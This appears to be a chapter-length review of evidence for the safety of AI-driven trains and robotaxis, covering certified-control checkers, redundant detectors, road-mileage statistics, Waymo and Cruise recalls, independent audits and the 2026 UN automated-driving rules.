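Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, built a checker for three German shunting signs. One means stop and the other two allow the train to pass. Each shows a pair of similar shapes, and the signs differ mainly in the angle of those shapes, which is 0, 45 or 90 degrees.

A neural network finds a sign and passes a certificate with the image, the type of sign and its position to a checker. The checker cuts out the sign, converts it to greyscale and looks for outlines. It accepts the sign if it finds two outlines that do not overlap, are similar in size and angle, and are within 18 degrees of the expected angle. This takes about 0.7 milliseconds.

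Roßbach and Leuschel tested three sizes of network on 28,283 images containing 43,638 signs:

| Network | Correct detections, without and with the checker | False detections, without and with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million parameters | 25,514 → 21,714 | 4,597 → 2 |
| 11.2 million parameters | 26,790 → 22,831 | 3,545 → 3 |
| 25.9 million parameters | 22,728 → 20,460 | 5,944 → 0 |

The checker removed almost every false detection, but also between 10% and 15% of the correct ones. It cannot find signs that the network missed. Even the best network missed 39% of the signs, and this rose to 48% when the checker rejected some of its correct detections. The results may not hold on a real railway, because the researchers made the images by pasting altered copies of a few signs onto pictures taken from trains.

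### A train that never moves is perfectly safe

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) combines this checker with a formal model of a shunting yard and a safety shield. The researchers had already verified the train's steering system mathematically, assuming that it always received correct information about signals. They then dropped this assumption and used the output of a real neural network.

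At each step, the simulation chose a picture from videos of the track to match the train's position and the current signal. The shield used a map of the signals. It ignored detections in places where the map showed no signal, and it stopped the train if the network found no signal where the map showed one. Each run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further, for example because it had reached a stop signal.

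Gruteser and colleagues tried six configurations, with 500 runs of each. Distance is in the simulation's own units.

| Safety shield | Certificate checker | Safe runs | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 |
| No | For all signals except stop | 100% | 6.1 |
| No | For all signals | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Yes | For all signals except stop | 80.4% | 247.0 |
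| Yes | For all signals | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The two perfect scores have no value as evidence because in all 1,000 of those runs, the network soon detected a nonexistent stop signal and the train stopped before it reached a real one. Gruteser and colleagues point out that a train that does not drive at all is 100% safe but not useful. A safety case for a checker therefore needs a claim about how often the system can still do its job.

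Among the trains that made progress, the one with only the shield had the most safe runs, although its lead over the one that also checked signals other than stop is small enough to be chance. Adding the full checker made the train more dangerous. Inspection of the runs showed that the network would correctly detect a signal that allowed the train to pass, the signal would change to stop, and the train would drive on if the checker wrongly rejected the new detection. The shield did not prevent this because the network had already found a signal at that position.

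These percentages do not predict accident rates. In the simulation, a quarter of the steps changed the surroundings, for instance by switching a signal, so signals may have changed just ahead of the train far more often than they would in practice. But the experiment shows that two safety measures can work worse together than one does alone, so testing them separately is not enough.

### When the argument for a checker fails

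An argument that relies on a checker needs four premises: the checker is right, it has enough information, it acts in time, and the system has a safe state to reach.

The sign checker wrongly accepted a few images that met all its rules but did not show the expected sign. Stricter limits on the angle would have excluded the example that Roßbach and Leuschel show, but would also have rejected more genuine signs. They had also not yet verified that their program implements its rules correctly, so it was not ready to support a safety case.

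Missing information is harder to fix. The sign checker receives only the network's detections, so it cannot catch a stop sign that the network missed. The shield has a map, but the map does not show whether a signal currently means stop.

Today's robustness provers are too slow to use as checkers on a moving vehicle. Many of the competition tasks allow 100 seconds for a single image, and a train at 100 km/h would travel 2.8 kilometres in that time. Even an instant decision can come too late. In one SMIRK test, the car began to brake at the first opportunity and still hit the pedestrian at almost full speed.

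A train can usually stop safely, but not if there is a fire in the tunnel. Sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash. A program that recommends treatment for sepsis may have no safe state. If a checker blocks every doubtful dose, a patient with low blood pressure may receive neither drugs nor fluid, which is one of the hazards the developers were trying to avoid.

### Two detectors instead of one

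A second detector can supply some of the information a checker lacks, because it may find an obstacle that the first one misses. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses such a design for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h.

Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the module. The train carries three such modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track.

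Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, because published reports suggest that neither kind of channel can yet get below 2%. If the channels fail independently, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16%. They also assume that an obstacle or poor visibility occurs twice a day, so a single module would make a dangerous error about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. (Their paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs.) For three independent modules, the rate is:

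(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This rate is about 300 times lower than the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which allows one dangerous miss in ten million hours. The researchers conclude that such a train could be acceptably safe with cameras alone.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, since it covers only times when there is an obstacle or the images are poor. If each of the six channels independently raised a false alarm in 1% of checks on a clear track, the train would brake in 5.9% of those checks.

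### Failures with a common cause

The result depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose that two channels each miss 1% of obstacles. If they are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as fog:

| Source of joint misses | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 10% of 1% | 0.1% |
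| Separate causes that happen to coincide | 0.9% × 0.9% | 0.0081% |
| Total | | About 0.11% |

The pair now misses about eleven times as often as it would with independent channels. Nearly all of its misses come from the shared cause, so adding more channels with the same weakness would hardly help.

Channels that share no parts can still fail together when the same conditions are difficult for both. Suppose that a tenth of obstacles appear at dusk, and that each channel misses 10% of those and no others. Each channel then misses 1% of all obstacles. Even if the channels fail independently at dusk, both miss 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of all obstacles, ten times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently across all conditions.

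Gleirscher and colleagues recognize fog, snow and sandstorms as common causes, which can make several cameras fail together. They expect at least one camera to detect when successive images show no shapes or only random noise, and to trigger an emergency stop. This should work in dense fog, but in thinner fog the camera might still show the nearby track clearly while a person 300 metres away is invisible.

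To test whether the two channels judge images in similar ways, the researchers propose finding the pixels that determine each channel's answer and checking statistically whether the two sets are related. This is a poor test of whether the channels make the same mistakes. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so a relationship is not necessarily a bad sign. Two detectors that rely on different pixels could still both miss a person in a grey coat against grey stones.

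The design can tolerate very few shared failures. If the train meets an obstacle or poor visibility twice a day, the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all three modules to fail together in only 1.2 of every million such events. Each individual module fails in 1,600 per million, so no more than about one module failure in 1,300 can have a cause that affects all three. If one in ten did, the rate of joint failure would be about 130 times the limit.

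Testing the complete system directly would require about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss, according to the zero-failure formula. It would be more practical to add radar and laser sensors, as Gleirscher and colleagues also suggest, because weather that obscures a camera's view may affect them less. The safety case would still need evidence of how often the different sensors miss the same obstacle. The European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. A neural network's mistakes are not random in that sense, because every copy of the network makes the same ones.

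## Evidence from vehicles in service

If fog or dusk makes two detectors fail together, the failures will eventually appear in the record of a fleet in public service. However, the fleet must drive a very long distance before the worst outcomes appear there.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure rule to roads for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They treated each mile as one trial. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and, at 95% confidence:

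n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles, and the result would be evidence that they are as safe as human drivers only if nobody died. Estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would need even more miles for the same precision because deaths would be rarer. Comparing injury rates takes much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to match them.

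*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This inaccuracy does not affect RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial formula, and it has little effect on a calculation with 96 expected deaths.

### Using evidence from before the first mile

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything the developer knew about the car before the road test. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new kind of car, and when there are few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's details.

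Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, require only a confidence θ that the death rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. They then use the least favourable prior that fits this belief. For a record without deaths, that prior gives a probability of θ to a rate of exactly ε and the remaining probability to a rate just above the limit *p*, because a car only slightly worse than the limit is the hardest to expose. To reach confidence *c* that the rate is within the limit, the fleet must drive this many miles without a death:

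n ≈ ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

In their example, *p* is the human death rate, ε is one hundredth of it and *c* is 95%. They give the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the formula supplies the other two:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 49% | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
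| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much the required mileage depends on the prior. A developer who is already 95% sure of the stronger claim needs no road test for the weaker one. The reduction from 275 to 69 million miles is therefore justified only if there is good evidence for the 90% prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems such as runtime monitors, but they describe justifying strong enough beliefs as an unsolved problem. The calculation also assumes that the miles are independent and carry equal risk.

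If a death occurs, the formula requires about 1.56 billion miles instead of 69 million, given 90% prior confidence. Under the least favourable prior, the car is then either almost perfect, which makes a death nearly impossible, or slightly worse than a human driver, which makes a death much more likely. This requirement is harsh, but a developer who wants a lower one has to justify a more detailed prior.

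### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
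| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer than in the benchmark, and those that injured cyclists were 86% rarer. The improvement was smallest for front-to-rear crashes between vehicles, which were 48% rarer and made up about half of all Waymo crashes with injuries.

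Waymo did this analysis itself. Its method comes from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, that paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Outsiders can recalculate the results, because the crash data come from reports that Waymo must send to the federal regulator and Waymo publishes the remaining data. The reinsurer Swiss Re has also worked with Waymo on insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

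To compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads, Waymo takes police crash records and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Police never learn of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any reported injury" to compensate. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably understates human crash rates slightly.

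The comparison still cannot adjust for the greater danger of driving late at night, because the mileage data do not record the time of day. None of the cities has much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. This makes it the right benchmark for judging whether Waymo has reduced injuries in these cities, but not whether its cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

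Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its figures. The rates imply about three crashes with serious injuries, where average drivers would have had about 58. The exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. But Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" for this outcome if it can't get the police report in time. With so few crashes, a handful of late reports could change the rate noticeably.

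The figures for single cities are weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars drove 8.6 million miles. Average drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and there is about a 15% chance that they would have had none.

Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison, even across the whole fleet's mileage. At the 2013 national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths would barely differ from that of average drivers. Waymo says that it has too few miles for a significant result and does not report fatal crashes separately. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Counting this death raises the mileage needed for a significant result from 275 million to about 435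 million. Leaving the crash out because the Waymo car was not at fault would be fair only if the benchmark also left out crashes in which human drivers were not at fault.

### Do old miles count for the current car?

Waymo pools the 271.3 million miles from many software releases, and notes that recent releases account for most of them because the fleet has grown. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but a safety case has to support a claim about how the release in use will drive in the future.

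Waymo reported in an earlier update that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so a release that stays in service for eight weeks collects about 32 million miles. Over that distance, average drivers would have about 120 crashes with injuries, including about seven with serious injuries. Eight weeks of driving can therefore provide useful evidence about a release's rates of both kinds of crash, but only after the release is already carrying passengers. Average drivers would cause only about 0.35 deaths over the same distance, so eight weeks without a death provide almost no evidence about the release's fatality rate.

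Zhao and colleagues examined the trend across releases by fitting statistical models of software improvement to 528 occasions over 51 months when a human took over from a Waymo test car. The models were useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car was safe. If the latest update had made the car much worse, the models would not reflect this until the next failure.

A change of surroundings is easier to handle if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its invented example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor is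 84% confident that the car meets its target of at most one failure in a thousand situations. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises this confidence to 90%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would, and further winter driving adds very little.

Miles driven under the old conditions therefore count for much less, even when the new conditions are easier. A company that moves from Phoenix to a snowy city cannot use the same argument, because it has no good reason to think the new conditions are at least as easy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work.

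### From an alarm to a revised claim

Old evidence can suddenly lose its value, so the developer needs to notice quickly when a claim stops being true. A safety performance indicator is a quantity measured in service that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for such indicators. In a dynamic safety case, each indicator is linked to a claim and has a threshold. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer treats the claim, and every claim that depends on it, as doubtful until somebody corrects the system, restricts its use or revises the argument.

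The alarm threshold has to separate real changes from chance. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week and wrongly passes one in a thousand, or two a week on average. With the threshold at six a week, chance alone will cause an alarm about once every 60 weeks. If a new release raises the rate to five in a thousand, the alarm has a 93% chance of going off in the first week.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows the whole sequence. American drivers must wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, so a safety case needs a claim that the car stays put until the bus has finished. These are the main events of 2025 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator:

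| Date | Event | Role in a dynamic safety case |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues a release with a new way of predicting what other road users will do. | The system changes. |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it. | Monitoring records the first known failure. |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in the number of cars passing buses with the stop arm out. | The indicator raises the alarm. |
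| October | They find that the software sometimes decides that the car is blocking the bus and moves on to clear the way. | The claim is false, and the cause is known. |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 vehicles. | The developer corrects the system. |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a formal recall. | |

No collision occurred, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. The feature for clearing the way had been in earlier releases without causing this behaviour, but it became dangerous when Waymo changed a different part of the software. It was therefore wrong to assume that evidence about an unchanged feature remains valid after a change elsewhere.

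The revised claim is that the software gives a school bus's stop signals priority over clearing the way. The update was meant to make this true, but cars kept passing buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin school district's complaint that five of its 19 recorded violations came after Waymo gave reassurances about software updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update.

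That explanation does not cover an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether a school bus with active signals was present. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Besides a claim about the software, the safety case therefore needs a claim that remote assistants answer correctly, or that the car will wait even if they don't.

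In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Citations are a poor indicator because they depend on a camera or a police officer catching the violation. The share of stopped buses that Waymo's cars wrongly pass would be better evidence.

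### Claims that nobody had tested or written

Indicators are useful only for claims that somebody has thought of. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and drove on. This would have counted as a success in a test of the detector. The safety case lacked a well-supported claim that the car stops when it detects water it may not be able to cross.

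That recall covers versions going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for four years, during which the fleet drove most of its miles. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood. In effect, it narrowed the ODD until it had a permanent solution. The safety case then relies on predicting where floods will occur, so it also needs evidence that those predictions are reliable.

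The freeway recalls exposed a false assumption that a problem was limited to one city. Jacobs reports in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that an incident occurred on 11 April 2026 and five similar ones followed in Phoenix on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving only in Phoenix, which made sense only if the cause was peculiar to that city. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, and that the company suspended all freeway driving the next day.

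NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second resembles the school-bus fault because in both, a rule that was sensible by itself overrode a more important one. A developer could test each rule separately and still miss this conflict, so the safety case needs a claim about which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

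Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November after a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States and issued another recall, although it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles recalled at 4,488. The company's low injury rates are weak evidence of safety on freeways, because its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

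A recall filed on the same day followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer until something briefly hid the officer from view. The missing claim was that an instruction still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight.

The most serious example comes from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her underneath it for about six metres.

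Cruise designed its cars to pull over after a collision, which is often sensible because a car stopped in traffic is itself a hazard. The design relied on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit and where that person or object was. The safety case needed a claim that the car does not move after a collision until it has established that nobody is under it or touching it. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stopped after such a crash.

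Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to show that the rate was lower, far more than Cruise had driven. A hazard analysis done before any driving could have identified the possibility of a person under the car.

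## Evidence from independent assessment and regulatory approval

A vehicle's developers can easily overlook a claim that its safety case needs, such as that nobody is under a stopped car. An outside assessor may notice the gap before anybody is hurt. However, the assessor's approval is indirect evidence, because it records the assessor's opinion of the developers' evidence. It adds new facts about the vehicle only if the assessor runs tests.

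### What an assessor does

Torc, an American developer of driverless trucks, asks its outside assessor to evaluate the framework of its safety case, the strength of the arguments and the quality of the evidence for each claim.

For the hypothetical warehouse robot, an assessor would first check the structure of the diagram and ask whether detection and braking together are enough to prevent contact. The assessor would then examine how some of the evidence was produced. If the testers triggered the brakes with a switch, their records leave out the time the detector's report takes to reach the brakes, so they do not fully support the claim that the robot stops within one second of a report. If the same six people made all 5,000 staged approaches, the detector tests are weaker evidence than 5,000 approaches by many different people would be. The assessor would also challenge the assumption that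 nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, which an hour of watching the aisles might disprove.

*The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers had difficulty applying AMLAS because many of its claims contain the word "sufficient", and what is sufficient for one claim depends on the others. For instance, how good the training data must be depends on how accurate the model must be. An assessor who approves each claim separately may therefore miss that the claims do not fit together.

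An assessor can also run tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, summarizes draft guidance on such tests for the new UN rules on automated driving. The assessor may choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case and test the vehicle inside its ODD, at the boundary or outside it. Tests at the boundary are a good use of limited time because the vehicle has to both drive safely and notice that conditions are changing.

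### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

An assessor can compare a safety case with standards. According to Wolny and colleagues, UL 4600 is meant to ensure that a safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. A company can include its compliance with other standards, such as ISO 26262, in the case. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, treats the safety case as the main product of the safety work. It describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a company can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains.

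ISO/PAS 8800 leaves companies to set their own AI safety requirements. A company must decide how many pedestrians its detector may miss, and at what distance. Two companies could both follow the document and choose limits that differ by a factor of ten, and an assessor who checked only for conformity would have to accept both. Wolny and colleagues therefore doubt that following such guidance guarantees a strong enough safety argument.

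### Edge Case's review of Aurora

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the United States, hired the engineering firm Edge Case in early 2026 to review its safety case. Over three months, Edge Case examined the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that Edge Case selected. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case* describes the sample as representative of the supporting evidence. The reviewers compared the case with UL 4600, ISO 26262, material from NHTSA and guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. They found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

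All three findings concern the safety case, which could have these qualities and still contain a false claim about the truck. In its announcement, Edge Case goes further, presenting the result as a sign that Aurora's system is ready for American highways and stating that hard facts support Aurora's claims. A sample can show such support for the claims in it, but with less certainty for the rest.

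The announcement gives neither the number of claims nor the size of the sample. Suppose that a case has 1,000 claims and that the assessor checks 100 of them at random, always recognizing bad evidence:

| Claims with bad evidence, out of 1,000 | Chance that the sample contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 28 | 5% |

If all 100 claims pass, the assessor can be 95% confident only that at most 28 of the 1,000 have bad evidence. That is a good result for the overall quality of the work, but one false claim can be enough to cause a death. Checking the claims whose failure would be most dangerous would catch more of the serious errors, but the assessor would learn little about the other claims. The review of the whole structure matters because neither kind of sample can include a claim that nobody wrote.

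Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case states that he has no part in selecting projects and does not review or influence its reports. These restrictions address direct interference, but Edge Case's employees may still find it awkward to criticize a company run by one of their directors. Aurora also chose Edge Case and presumably paid it.

Edge Case has a different kind of conflict at Torc. Torc (2025) announced a "strategic collaboration" in which Edge Case would assess Torc's safety case and help make it clearer and quicker to develop. A reviewer whose earlier advice shaped part of a case is partly judging its own work. Nothing suggests that either relationship changed a finding, but outsiders have only the announcements to go on, so they have reason to give these reviews less weight than reviews by a firm with no such ties.

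The external review still adds to Aurora's own checks because an outsider has less reason to interpret an ambiguous result favourably. Aurora assigns each claim to an internal team, which has to produce the evidence for it, and a team that has spent months on a function may lean towards a favourable reading.

### Waymo's method and its audit

Waymo published its safety-case method in 2023, in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. The method covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. It also includes a separate assessment of the case's credibility, based on whether the acceptance criteria are sufficient and whether the company has measured performance against them in a trustworthy way. Publishing the method lets outsiders criticize the reasoning, but they can't check the results without the evidence.

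Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety-case programme. The auditors read Waymo's policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the case, then interviewed employees to check whether they followed them. They concluded that the programme followed all of AVSC's guidance on assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, the international standard for assurance cases. An earlier edition of that standard set no requirements for the quality of a case, so meeting it may mainly show that a case has the required form.

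TÜV SÜD had also audited Aurora in 2024, but that audit covered the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for making safety decisions, handling concerns and measuring how well the organization manages safety. The three reviews therefore looked at different things:

| | Aurora, 2024 | Waymo, 2025 | Aurora, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | TÜV SÜD | TÜV SÜD | Edge Case |
| Subject | How the company manages safety | How the company writes and manages its safety case | The safety case itself |
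| Method | Review of policies and interviews, including one with the chief executive | Review of policies and interviews | Review of the whole structure and a sample of claims |
| Result | The company consistently follows industry practice. | The programme follows industry guidance and an international standard. | The case has a good structure, largely follows industry practice and is up to date. |

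None of the announcements describes a vehicle test. Edge Case's review is the most relevant to whether the claims are true, because only Edge Case reports examining claims from the safety case itself. An advantage of TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo is that its announcement mentions no director shared by the two companies.

Events soon showed that an approved procedure is weak evidence for any particular claim. Waymo decided on its school-bus recall within about a month of the announcement. The remote assistant who gave the wrong answer about a school bus in January worked in a programme that the auditors had also approved, after a several-day site visit. These failures do not prove the audit wrong, because people who follow good procedures still make mistakes.

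### The UN rules of June 2026

Aurora and Waymo chose to have these reviews. In countries that require approval before sale, a government authority will have to judge the safety case. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an article by an American law firm on the earlier draft, describe the main duties:

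| Requirement | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run audited procedures for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. |
| Safety case | Show through claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. |
| Combined test methods | Test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. |
| In-service monitoring and reporting | Monitor performance after release, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. |
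| Data storage | Record safety-related data and protect the records from tampering. |

As a general standard, the rules require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They also contain broad requirements, such as that its driving must not cause a collision, but they set no numerical limits on performance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

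This approach suits vehicles with very different ODDs, since no single test would be right for both a motorway truck and a city taxi. But it also lets each company propose the standard its own vehicle has to meet. Under draft guidance in another list of UN documents from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), manufacturers are expected to explain how they define a competent and careful driver and how they apply that definition. As with driverless trains, the standard can be strict or very lenient depending on the human baseline chosen.

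Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organization, raised the same objection to the draft. It said the comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria that companies can certify against and regulators can check.

The tests also have gaps. In September 2026, Britain listed requirements in the UN text that have no matching provision for assessment, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. An assessor could therefore complete every listed check and still leave some requirements unexamined. GlobalAutoRegs also records that the drafters removed a reference to statistical methods from the guidance on testing how the vehicle responds when it can't continue driving normally (its fallback response). Under the guidance, manufacturers should instead explain which scenarios they chose and how many. The number matters because, by the zero-failure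 formula, 20 successful fallbacks in 20 independent, representative trials support only a claim that the failure rate is at most 14%.

### Who judges, and when the rules apply

The forum adopted two parallel texts because countries regulate cars differently. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement for countries where a regulator must approve a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

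Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority judges the safety case. Countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 agreement recognize one another's approvals, so one authority's mistake can put an unsafe vehicle on the roads of many countries. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for an authority's competence also apply to countries that receive an approval, and Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This avoids repeating the same work in every country, but a manufacturer could seek approval from the least demanding authority.

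Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and enter into force the same day. UN News had expected it to enter into force about a month after the June vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date for the guidance, so authorities may receive their first applications before the guidance is final.

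Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind manufacturers by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, or explain in writing why it cannot.

The United States has no federal regulation specifically for automated driving, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its law. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until 31 July 2027. In March 2026, it also proposed extending its incident reporting rules for three years in a shorter form (NHTSA, 2026). A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand the agency's authority and replace state rules with a clearer federal framework.

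Under self-certification, a vehicle might be on the road before anyone has critically reviewed its safety case. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants either the regulator or independent experts to check them, and companies to report miles driven as well as crashes.

The UK government published ten draft safety principles on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. Once final, they will guide the Secretary of State in deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The National Law Review reports that, under the draft, comparisons with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances and represent sober, attentive British drivers who obey traffic rules. Waymo's published comparison would not meet this standard because it is with drivers on American roads, including drunk drivers.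 Under the draft, manufacturers should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group of road users, which is close to the fairness claim in the BIG Argument.

China plans a national standard for July 2027. Its representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. More detailed rules would make manufacturers easier to compare but could fit unusual designs badly.

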